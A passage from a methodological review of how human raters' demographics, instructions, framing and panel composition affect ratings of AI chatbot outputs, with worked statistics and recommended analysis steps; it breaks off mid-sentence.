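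An effect's absence from these results is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The analysis used horseshoe priors, which assume that most effects are close to zero. They push small or uncertain estimates towards zero and change large, clear ones little. This sensibly limits false discoveries when there are 455 candidate effects and 262 raters, but it will also hide many small, real differences. In POPQUORN, the priors aren't the main reason the group differences disappeared, since the refit in the table didn't use them. The Measuring Hate Speech data has no comparable refit, so the priors may matter more there.

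### Confounding with sensitivity and difficulty

Even with enough people in each group, a gap may be due to a confounder rather than demographics. A confounder is a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. For example, if one group happens to receive more ambiguous comments, its ratings will agree less with any standard, whatever its raters believe.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, looked for confounders because earlier studies disagreed about whether language models' ratings most resemble those of White women, White people of either gender or Asian Americans. They combined five datasets with about 220,000 ratings and had three language models rate the same texts. Their regression predicted whether a model gave exactly the same label as a human rater, so the results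 describe agreement between models and people and are only indirect evidence of how people rate.

A regression on gender, ethnicity and dataset explained very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015. (Pseudo-R² measures how well a model fits yes-or-no outcomes, and higher is better.) The value rose to 0.213 when the team added four more factors:

- how much the raters of a text disagreed with each other
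- how high a rater's label ranked among all the labels for that text, as a measure of sensitivity
- how close the rater was to the average of their own demographic group
- the label itself.

Some of this improvement is built into the measures. When people give a text different labels, a model's single label can't match them all, so disagreement necessarily predicts mismatches. Comparing 0.015 with 0.213 therefore overstates how much we learn about raters from the confounders, but it does show that demographics alone predict agreement poorly.

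In all five datasets, the models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters. The gap remained after the team added the other factors to the regression. However, the regression had no term for individual raters, so the objection to POPQUORN's ratings also applies to these 219,359. The gap's appearance in all five datasets is better evidence than its small p-value.

Group size can also distort this kind of comparison. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the POPQUORN comments correlated at 0.67 with the average White rating and 0.42 with the average Black rating. Pei and Jurgens had found a similar pattern when they compared their new ratings with older offensiveness scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they inferred that the older scores probably came mostly from White raters.

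But a typical comment had about seven White raters and only one Black rater, so the averages for Black raters are noisier, like those of the smaller group in the video-clip study. If we treat the raters' alpha of 0.29 as the reliability of one rating, this noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.41 with one Black rater or 0.51 with two. So most of the gap could come from the number of Black raters rather than their views.

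### How much of the variation demographics explain

Several studies report how much of the variation in ratings demographics explain, but one of the figures is misleading. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 7,000 tweets, each labeled sexist or not by six people. The abstract says demographic factors account for 8% of the variation, but in the results section that 8% also includes residual error.

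The 8% appears to be all residual error. The published variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for raters and 0.30 for language, and a logistic model adds a fixed variance of about 3.29 for the randomness of each yes-or-no label. The total is 42.85, and 3.29 is 7.7% of it. The demographic effects aren't part of this total, so the 8% doesn't measure them. Differences between individual raters account for about 13% of the total.

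The study's comparison of two regressions is more useful. In the simpler regression, which treated all labels as independent, every demographic difference was highly significant. When the other regression included baselines for raters and tweets, the differences by gender and age disappeared, as did the one between people with bachelor's and master's degrees. But three groups were still less likely to call a tweet sexist: raters from Africa compared with those from Europe, Latino raters compared with White raters, and raters with only a high-school education compared with those with a bachelor's degree. Some group differences can therefore remain after accounting for individual raters. The team also gave extra weight to rare groups and labels, which can distort standard errors, so it would help to check these results without the weights.

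*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) calculates how much of the variation in ten sets of ratings was explained by recorded information about the raters, with a separate baseline for each text. The share was 2.9% for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness in POPQUORN, and 9.1% for irony in another dataset. The highest share, 10.6%, was for a toxicity dataset that also recorded raters' attitudes and online behavior. For comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

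Even the 2.9% may be too high, because with more than a dozen demographic categories and only 262 raters, some of the variation will line up with the categories by chance. It could also be too low, because Hu and Collier's regression included no interactions between characteristics, so it would miss a pattern like the one for age and politics.

Groups can also differ sharply on particular content even when group membership explains little of the overall variation in verdicts. For example, suppose two equally large groups judge 100 chatbot replies. On 95 of them, both groups say "unsafe" equally often, 30% of the time on average. On the other five, which all mock one group's religion, 80% of that group says "unsafe" but only 20% of the other group does. The overall rates differ by just three percentage points, and group membership explains about 0.1% of the variation in verdicts, yet the groups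 reach opposite majority verdicts on all five replies. A company measuring its chatbot's overall rate of unsafe replies could ignore this difference, but one checking whether the chatbot insults religious users would need to take it into account.

### Predicting individual ratings

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) asked whether demographics help to predict a particular person's ratings. Their paper, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, is named after the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group's average holds for each member. They trained a program on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person, and then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.

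The shared components made no significant difference, and the program did just as well when the team assigned people to groups at random as a control. For women's ratings, accuracy on a 100-point measure was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. Since the program had already learned from each person's own ratings, the experiment shows that demographics add little once a person's habits are known. It can't show how useful demographics are for predicting the ratings of someone whose ratings the program hasn't seen.

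In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and the DICES safety verdicts. When the model predicted how raters in the training data would judge new texts, giving it their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly. An arbitrary ID number for each rater helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave no further improvement. For raters who weren't in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

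The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, so the demographic description was enough to identify them. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. This means the model had mainly learned to recognize individuals. The original POPQUORN analysis had the same problem of confusing individuals with groups.

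The evidence is mixed. The 2025 paper cites an earlier experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Groups can also differ on average even when demographics predict individual ratings poorly. If two groups differ by 0.2 points on average but the people within each group differ by much more, knowing someone's group will barely improve a guess about their ratings. The gap could still be real and shift an average over thousands of people. These experiments are a good reason not to substitute a demographic profile for a person's ratings, but they don't show whether groups differ on average.

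### Steps in a sound analysis

1. Keep every individual rating, with an ID for the rater and another for the item. Nobody can recover the raters' habits from a file of item averages.

2. Count people before counting ratings. With an ICC of 0.2, the 36,400 verdicts in DICES would be worth only about 500 independent ones in a comparison between groups.

3. Check which items each group rated. If one group received harder or more offensive items, compare the groups only on items that both of them rated.

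4. Calculate one number per rater, such as the average distance between their scores and other people's scores for the same items. Plot these numbers by group and see whether one or two people account for the gap. A many-facet Rasch model, like the equation for the news summaries, estimates each rater's severity more carefully. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one on the Measuring Hate Speech data to place language models and human raters on the same scale.

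5. Fit a multilevel model with baselines for both items and raters:

   rating = overall average + group difference + item baseline + rater baseline + remaining noise

6. If the groups may differ on particular content, choose that content before looking at the results. Add an interaction between group and content, and let each rater have a personal reaction to the content as well as a personal baseline.

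7. Report the gap in points on the rating scale, with its interval, and compare it with the smallest gap that would change a decision. An interval from −0.13 to 0.50 means that the study was too small to answer the question. An interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would mean that any difference is probably too small to matter.

8. Test the result on other people. One way is to split the raters at random, as Maurer and colleagues did with D3CODE, and see whether the gap appears in both halves. Another check is to shuffle the group labels, as suggested for HUMAINE. The shuffling has to move whole people between groups. Shuffling the labels of single ratings would break up each person's habits and make the gap look far more certain than it is.

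## Testing how instructions and framing change ratings

Instructions are easier to study than demographics because an evaluator can assign them at random. If half the raters get one wording, half get another, and everyone rates the same items, the evaluator can attribute any gap beyond chance to the wording. An evaluator can't assign people an age or a country, so there is always some doubt about what causes a gap between demographic groups. An instruction effect is a change in ratings caused by the wording, order or layout of what raters read. A framing effect is a change caused by what raters are told about the system they are judging.

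Random assignment doesn't remove raters' personal habits, so the number of people who see each version still matters more than the number of ratings.

### Question order and screen layout

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people in the US judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They all read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In every layout, they collected three ratings for each of 3,000 tweets.

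| Layout | Ratings marking hate speech | Ratings marking offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

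The single screen produced the fewest marks of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

Each person rated about 49 tweets, so the design effect applies here too. If all the ratings were independent, the gap between 26.8% and 33.5% would be 9.8 times its standard error. With the ICC of 0.2 assumed earlier for POPQUORN, it is still about 3 times, so the layout probably changed the ratings.

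The evidence on question order is weaker. Swapping the two screens lowered the hate speech share by 1.4 points, from 29.6% to 28.2%. The paper reports a t-statistic of 5.93 for this gap after allowing for raters' habits. But treating every rating as independent gives a t-statistic of about 2.1, which drops to about 0.6 with an ICC of 0.2. Matching the ratings by tweet would raise these figures somewhat, but probably not enough to rule out chance.

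An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, found a much larger order effect. Raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The gap was 7.3 points in this study and 1.4 in the other, so an evaluator can't correct new ratings by subtracting an order effect from someone else's study.

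Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet between layouts. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60. These values are not enough to establish a large effect of layout, because each majority label came from only three people and the disagreement includes a lot of ordinary noise between raters. If 60% of all potential raters would call a tweet hateful, two panels of three people using the same layout would reach opposite majority verdicts 46% of the time.

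A fairer check would compare how often two people agree on a tweet when they used the same layout and when they used different ones. Only the difference between those two rates is evidence about the layout. The researchers also trained language models to classify tweets using the labels from each layout, and the results suggest a modest effect. The models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, but they should have done better if each layout had produced its own consistent standard.

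Layout may matter more for chatbot responses, which are usually much longer than tweets. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks responses into claims and highlights them to help raters find the differences.

### Applying a standard or giving a personal view

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the Pope, and the company's policy allows jokes about religious leaders. A rater who finds the joke offensive should call it acceptable if she is applying the policy, and offensive if she is giving her own reaction. If the instructions don't specify which she should do, nobody can interpret her answer.

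In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these two kinds of instruction prescriptive and descriptive. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
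| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking raters about "criteria" and giving them a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal feelings. Raters also disagreed about much the same posts under both wordings, which suggests that those given only a short definition fall back on their own views. A team that wants raters to apply one standard has to write it out in detail.

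The high agreement in the last row shows that the guidelines worked, but they could still be wrong. The low agreement in the first row isn't a failure, because that group's task was to report personal views. It would be a failure if the team treated the group's majority vote as company policy.

Developers sometimes use their own judgment as the standard for raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The researchers marked down candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if raters are meant to apply the researchers' judgment to more examples, but ratings from people selected this way can't show what the public prefers.

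### Asking about features or about violations

Evaluators can ask raters about the same standard in two ways. If a dress code bans outfits that show a lot of skin, an evaluator can ask whether an outfit shows a lot of skin and then apply the ban, or ask whether the outfit breaks the code.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking people whether an item has features that a rule bans gives different results from asking whether it breaks the rule, though the two questions seem equivalent. The researchers invented codes for clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments, each banning three features. They collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each code. One group said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was "yes". The other group read the rule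 and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each group judged each item.

People who directly judged whether a rule was broken found fewer violations under all four codes. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters consider what a violation would mean for someone, such as a penalty for breaking the dress code. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that three questions give a rater three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being a mistaken "yes", 14% of harmless items will be counted as violations. Balagopalan and colleagues counter that people also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they had the rule. But those people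 picked the features as reasons after giving their verdict, and someone who has just said that a meal breaks no rule has little reason to mark it as high in sugar.

Whatever the cause, the effect matters for safety evaluations that combine many questions. In DICES, a single "yes" among 16 answers made the verdict "unsafe", so a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question would give about 15% of safe replies an "unsafe" verdict. The share of "unsafe" verdicts in DICES may therefore be higher than if raters had answered a single question about safety.

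In a third condition, Balagopalan and colleagues asked raters about the features again but explained the purpose of the labels, for example to judge whether meals were "healthy and wholesome". The results still differed from direct judgments about the rule, and for meals and pets they didn't differ significantly from the results without the explanation. The explanation didn't include any penalty, so this condition doesn't test whether raters hold back because of the consequences.

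Many raters would like to know the purpose of a task. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which over two-thirds believed knowing this would help them.

### Definitions and examples

Detailed rules can also make raters look more accurate than they are. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people judged whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group read a vague standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. A second group read precise rules, including that doorsteps must be no higher than 2 cm and ramps must have handrails. A third group read rules that left out the height limit and the handrails.

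Accuracy was 85.6% with the precise rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the vague standard. Offering a bonus for accuracy raised it by only about 2 points. But one of the researchers had set the correct answers by applying the precise rules, so a rater could follow the standard correctly and still be marked wrong. For example, this would happen to a rater who called a gentle ramp without a handrail barrier-free because a wheelchair user could climb it alone.

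The experiment therefore shows that people who know the rules behind an answer key match the key more often, which is useful to a company that wants its rules applied. It doesn't show that precise rules help raters judge more accurately whether an entrance is accessible, since no wheelchair users tested the entrances.

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) had a better answer key, because high-quality reference outlines already existed for its images. The researchers asked 864 people to outline medical instruments in 14,040 images from surgery. Some worked for one of four professional labeling companies, and the rest were Mechanical Turk workers. The instructions came in three versions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and the longer text with pictures.

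The longer text made no significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that detailed descriptions would help. Adding pictures reduced the number of severe errors, in which an outline missed the instrument completely, at all four companies and on Mechanical Turk. The median reduction was 33.9%. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images.

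Examples are less helpful when there is no right answer for them to illustrate. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked people to mark the important words in 100 film reviews, using seven versions of the instructions. Sample answers changed how much people marked but didn't make them agree more. People marked 45% of the words when the samples had long phrases marked, and 36% when the samples had only the key words marked. The most precise instruction defined a word as important if removing it would make the reader less confident about the reviewer's opinion. It produced the most agreement and the shortest answers, with 21% of the words marked.

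Chiang and Lee then used these answers to score methods that try to explain a language model's decisions by highlighting words in its input. The table shows scores for three of the methods under three of the instructions. Higher scores mean closer agreement with people.

| Instruction | Gradient | Smooth Gradient | Integrated Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
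| Mark parts critical for predicting the opinion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mark supporting parts, with long phrases as samples | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradient ranks first of these three methods under the precise instruction and last under the other two instructions, although its output for each review came from the same underlying scores. Someone choosing a method from only one of these rows could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which instruction the raters were given.

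The result is fragile because each review had only three raters per instruction, the scores come without margins of error, and most of the patterns didn't appear in a second dataset of commonsense questions. It still shows how an instruction can favor one system over another, which a uniform shift in severity couldn't do.

### Wording experiments on chatbot responses

There is little direct evidence on how wording affects people who rate chatbot responses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) had people compare two paths, not chatbot responses, and varied only the question they answered. It found that the wording can affect a system trained on their answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings.) Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater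 Agreement*, edited only the rubrics for LLM judges, not those for people.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that wording should matter most when raters have no settled opinion. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have never thought about, and that their answers then depend on whatever the question brings to mind. This problem may well arise when raters judge whether a reply about abortion is politically neutral, but it is unlikely when they choose between a clear answer and a confused one.

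Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters least consistent with themselves from two existing datasets. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters from a small panel will reverse some verdicts, so these changes should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of raters at random. Their own experiment on framing had only 15 participants, too few to show how large framing effects usually are.

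### What raters know about the author

Several recent experiments have kept a text the same and changed what readers were told about its author. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between passages written in a particular literary style. Swapping the "human" and "AI" labels moved their choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the passage with the human label.

The label can also affect judgments of reasoning. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people comments containing logical fallacies. People trusted a comment more, and were more likely to fall for its fallacy, when the label said that a human had written it, with or without help from AI.

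*LLM or Human?* (2026) found that truthfully telling raters who had written a research abstract raised their ratings of trust and quality for all kinds of abstracts, including those written by a language model. Average ratings of labeled and unlabeled texts are therefore not comparable.

Replacing people with LLM judges may not remove the bias caused by authorship labels. Nahar and colleagues found that three language models' ratings were comparatively stable across labels, but *The human-authorship halo* found that the 13 models it tested also favored text labeled as human-written.

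### Overselling and underselling a chatbot

Most evaluations compare one AI model with another, so a model's reputation matters more than whether a text's author is human. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reputation directly. Each of 162 people used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or a weak, middling or strong Claude model from Anthropic. A web page introduced the model with a name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model from the same company for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

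Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use before (1–5) | Intelligence before (1–7) | Change after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | Fell |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 | Fell slightly |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | Rose |

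The gap in perceived intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.67 points (p = 0.0009). Most of that gap came from underselling, since overselling raised the rating by only 0.13 points compared with an accurate description. The gap in usefulness was 0.25 points (p = 0.029).

Morabito and colleagues didn't correct these p-values for the number of tests. They made six comparisons of the ratings before use, and the simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008. The gap in intelligence ratings is significant at this threshold, but the gap in usefulness ratings isn't. They argue that finding the same pattern on two questionnaires is enough protection against false positives, but the same people filled in both, so the two results aren't independent.

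The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently. According to its account of the procedure, participants filled in the first questionnaire before they saw the web page. If so, the page can't have caused the differences in the table. The rest of the paper treats those ratings as a response to the page, so this may just be a writing error, but it needs clearing up before anyone relies on the result.

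Morabito and colleagues offer weak evidence for their main claim, that the gap narrowed with use but didn't close. They report how much the ratings changed but not the average ratings after use, and they don't test whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

A simple comparison of the groups after use would also be misleading, because they used different models. The strongest models can't be oversold in this design and the weakest can't be undersold, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group used one of the two weakest models, and 36 of the 54 in the undersold group used one of the two strongest. Even if people completely forgot the description, we would expect ratings to fall in the oversold group and rise in the undersold group.

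The design does allow a proper test, because equal numbers of people saw each of the three descriptions for every model. An analyst could compare the ratings that people gave after using the same model but seeing different descriptions. The test might still be inconclusive, because if the remaining gap were 0.2 standard deviations, about half the original gap in usefulness, comparing two groups of 54 people would detect it less than a fifth of the time.

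The result for work quality is clearer. GPT-5 scored what people had produced, and the scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's strength (p = 0.0006). They rose by only 0.14 with each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, which could easily be chance (p = 0.276). The 95% interval for the description runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so a modest effect remains possible.

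The description may also have changed how people used the model. On the acronym task, people in the oversold group sent more messages and kept them shorter, while those in the undersold group more often built on the model's suggestions. In evaluations where raters hold their own conversations, as in HUMAINE, a model's reputation could therefore affect what it produces as well as how people rate it. The acronym task always came last, so the difference may depend on the time spent with the model as well as on the kind of task.

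Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as they measure the model. That conclusion is too strong for anonymous leaderboards such as LMArena, where voters don't know which models they are comparing. The experiment is more relevant to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know which model they have. Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the effect of expectations there, because a rater's severity affects both models but a good reputation affects only one.

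### A procedure for testing instructions

Rating instructions depend on what the score is for, so evaluators need to decide that first. If the score will enforce a policy, raters need detailed guidelines and a direct question about whether the output breaks them. If it will describe what users think, raters should give their personal views, and evaluators shouldn't treat disagreement as error.

The next step is to pilot the wording on a small group that won't take part in the main study, and to ask them to explain the question in their own words. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both may answer very consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the problem. Repeated items are still worth including because they show which questions people answer almost at random. If raters are applying guidelines, they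 should record which one they used for each item, which helps distinguish a badly written rule from one the rater overlooked. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that most projects lose this information.

The main study should randomize the order of the items, the order of the questions and which model's response appears first, so that order effects don't consistently favor one model. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) randomized the order of both questions and response options. Order can still affect individual ratings, and if the rate of harmful replies depends on the order, randomizing can't reveal the true rate. The study should therefore save the order and report the results for each one.

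Hiding which model produced each response helps keep the model's reputation from influencing ratings. This means removing names from the screen and from the responses, since chatbots sometimes mention who made them. Morabito and colleagues hid the model, its description and the LLM judge's scores from the people who checked that judge's work. Raters may still recognize a model by its style, so researchers can ask them at the end to guess which model they saw. If they guess better than chance, the ratings may still reflect reputation.

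Finally, a team can write two versions of the instructions that it could reasonably have chosen, and randomly assign each rater to one of them. Every rater should score both models, so that model A's lead can be calculated for each rater as the average score for model A minus the average score for model B. How many raters to recruit, and which ones, is a separate decision. In this invented example, 50 people used each version, and their leads had a standard deviation of 0.5.

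| Instructions | A's average lead over B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "How helpful is this answer to the person who asked?" | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| "How well does this answer meet the four criteria below?" | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

A is ahead under both versions, but under the second the models could be equally good. The team should report both rows, because the combined lead of 0.20 doesn't show how much the result depends on the question. If B had clearly won under the second version, the team would have to decide which question fits its purpose, a choice it should make before seeing the scores.

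The report should also include the full instructions and screenshots. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions in medical image analysis hadn't published their labeling instructions, even though they were supposed to under the official reporting guideline.

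## Choosing raters and correcting their scores

Once a team knows what it will ask, it has to decide whom to ask. If a chatbot gives advice about medicines, pharmacists can judge whether the doses are right, and users can judge whether the advice is clear. A national sample can show whether the public would accept a health service that relies on the chatbot. People with a chronic illness may notice that it recommends a routine nobody in their position could keep up. These panels could give the same replies very different scores without anyone making a mistake.

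| Claim | Whom to recruit | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The doses are correct | Pharmacists | Check a reference work and find out who is right |
| Users find the advice clear | A random sample of users | Report the average for all users |
| The public would accept it | A national sample | Report the average, weighted to match the population |
| It suits people with a chronic illness | People with that illness | Report their result separately |

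Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" rating, which counts everyone's view, to "expert-driven" rating, which counts only some people's. They want teams to choose a point on it openly. Taking a majority vote among whoever signed up is also a choice, since it gives equal weight to everyone in the pool and none to anyone outside it.

Raters' expertise can come from life experience as well as professional training. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, describe a project that labeled Twitter images to detect paths to violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago. People with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students in social work who had trained for the task. Professional knowledge can also mislead raters. In another project they cite, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a text as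 stating a medical relation when it didn't, because they already knew the relation was true. Similarly, a pharmacist might think a chatbot's reply included a warning that it left out.

The easiest raters to recruit may not match any of these targets. American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the US population. Over 60% of US crowdworkers are women, while in most other countries the majority are men. Fleisig and colleagues recommend a large pool with a cap on how many ratings each person can give. They also warn against removing raters for disagreeing with the others. A safer way to detect carelessness is to check whether raters give the same answer when an item is repeated, or whether they correctly answer a few items that have only one defensible answer.

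### Disagreement as error or as difference

Suppose ten people judge a chatbot's reply, and six call it unsafe. Someone who thinks there is one right answer will conclude that at least four of them were wrong, while someone who thinks reasonable people differ about safety will treat the 60% as the result.

There is a good case for treating much disagreement as error. People misread, get tired and click at random, as some of the excluded DICES raters apparently did. Many questions also have right answers, such as whether a function returns the correct median. Fleisig and colleagues, who mostly oppose this view, accept that their own will be of limited use unless its supporters find ways to remove careless work without removing dissent.

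The case for treating disagreement as a difference in views rather than error is strongest when the same people are repeatedly outvoted, because random mistakes would fall on different people each time. Suppose one of the five raters on every item belongs to a minority that objects to jokes the other four accept. A majority vote will never side with that rater, so the team could delete all of the minority's ratings without changing any label.

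If each item has one correct score, averaging more raters' scores gets closer to it, provided their mistakes are independent. Adding raters won't help if they all like the friendly explanation and miss the bug. If people's judgments really differ, the average describes the views of a population, and a majority vote can badly distort those views. For example, if 60% of users object to each of 100 replies, a majority vote labels all 100 unsafe, although the average user objects to only 60.

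A team can partly test which view fits its data. It can give raters some items twice, then let them read each other's reasons and answer again. Answers that change on a second look are mostly noise. If raters understand the instructions, have heard the other side and still disagree, the team should report the disagreement. No statistical method can reliably separate noise from real disagreement using the ratings alone. *Beyond Consensus* still describes models that can distinguish meaningful perspectives from noise as an ideal.

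A company that keeps the individual ratings can still apply a rule when it needs a yes or no, such as withdrawing any reply that more than 30% of some group calls unsafe. That rule is easier to criticize and change than one hidden in a majority vote.

### Post-stratification

If the score should describe a population, the mix of raters affects the result. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 40% of older raters prefer model A to model B. In a pool that is 70% younger, A wins:

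0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

But if only 40% of the target population is younger, A loses:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

The second calculation, post-stratification, weights each group's result by the group's share of the target population instead of its share of the pool. Here each older rater counts as 2 people and each younger rater as 0.57.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it gives more weight to the few older raters. With 100 raters who each vote once, the margin of error grows from about 10 points to 11.5, so the 48% could be from 37% to 59%. The team would need about 3,300 raters with this mix of ages to distinguish 48% from an even split.

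Real rater pools can be just as lopsided. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares rater shares based on DICES with the US census. White people make up 25% of the raters but 60.5% of the population, and people aged 18–28 make up 45.7% of the raters but 25% of the population. The census shares for ethnicity add up to 110%, probably because Hispanic Americans are also counted under a race, so an analyst would have to make the categories match before calculating weights.

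Groups become very small when an analyst combines several characteristics. Three age groups, two genders, three levels of education and four ethnicities make 72 combinations, and a pool of 100 raters will leave many of them empty. The usual solution is multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes in two steps. The analyst fits a multilevel model that predicts the answer from people's characteristics, then weights the model's prediction for each combination by that combination's share of the population. When a combination has few raters, the prediction depends more on the answers of similar people. The weights require a census table of the full combinations, such as the number of Black women over 55 with a degree, rather than separate totals for age, gender and education. Petrova and colleagues used a similar approach to adjust the HUMAINE rankings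 to the US and British populations.

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, measured how much the multilevel model helps. Kim repeatedly drew small samples from a Korean survey of 8,675 people and used them to estimate how many people in each of 14 age and sex groups used services such as YouTube. With 100 respondents, the model was about as accurate as simple group averages from 384. The gain could be larger or smaller for ratings of AI outputs, which may follow age less closely than media habits do. The model's 95% intervals also contained the full survey's value less often than they should, only 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800.

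Post-stratification can't repair several other problems:

- Raters may differ from the rest of their group. Suppose half of older people take online surveys and prefer A 40% of the time, while the other half prefer it 30% of the time. The true figure for the population is then 45%, but reweighting still gives 48%.
- The analyst may adjust for the wrong characteristics. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) cites evidence that the choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of statistical model.
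- A group with no raters has no result to reweight. A multilevel model can guess from similar groups, but it has no way of noticing that the missing group is unusual.
- The outputs may be unrepresentative. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a change in the mix of conversations matters more in DICES than a change in the mix of raters.
- A small group can disappear in a correct average. The objections of a minority that makes up 2% of the population add at most two points to the national figure, so a team that needs to know about them has to recruit enough of its members and report their answers separately.

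### How many raters per item

Many projects collect between one and five ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports simulations at Google in which this was often too few to compare two models reliably, and more than ten were often needed. The simulations were based on real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and job-related tweets, and varied the number of items and the number of raters per item.

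A few raters aren't enough on items that divide people. If 60% of people would call a reply toxic, the share in a panel of five will typically be off by 22 points, and in a panel of ten by about 15. Majority votes improve even more slowly. Two panels of 11 people would still reach opposite verdicts on this reply 37% of the time.

According to Korn and Welty, the best way to split a rating budget between items and raters depends on the metric. More items usually help more than extra raters if a program only has to match the majority verdict, but each item needs more raters if the program has to reproduce the range of opinion. With the right split, around 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

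Those simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption. They simulated a comparison between two models that try to reproduce human safety verdicts, as an LLM judge might. On DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, the method works as follows:

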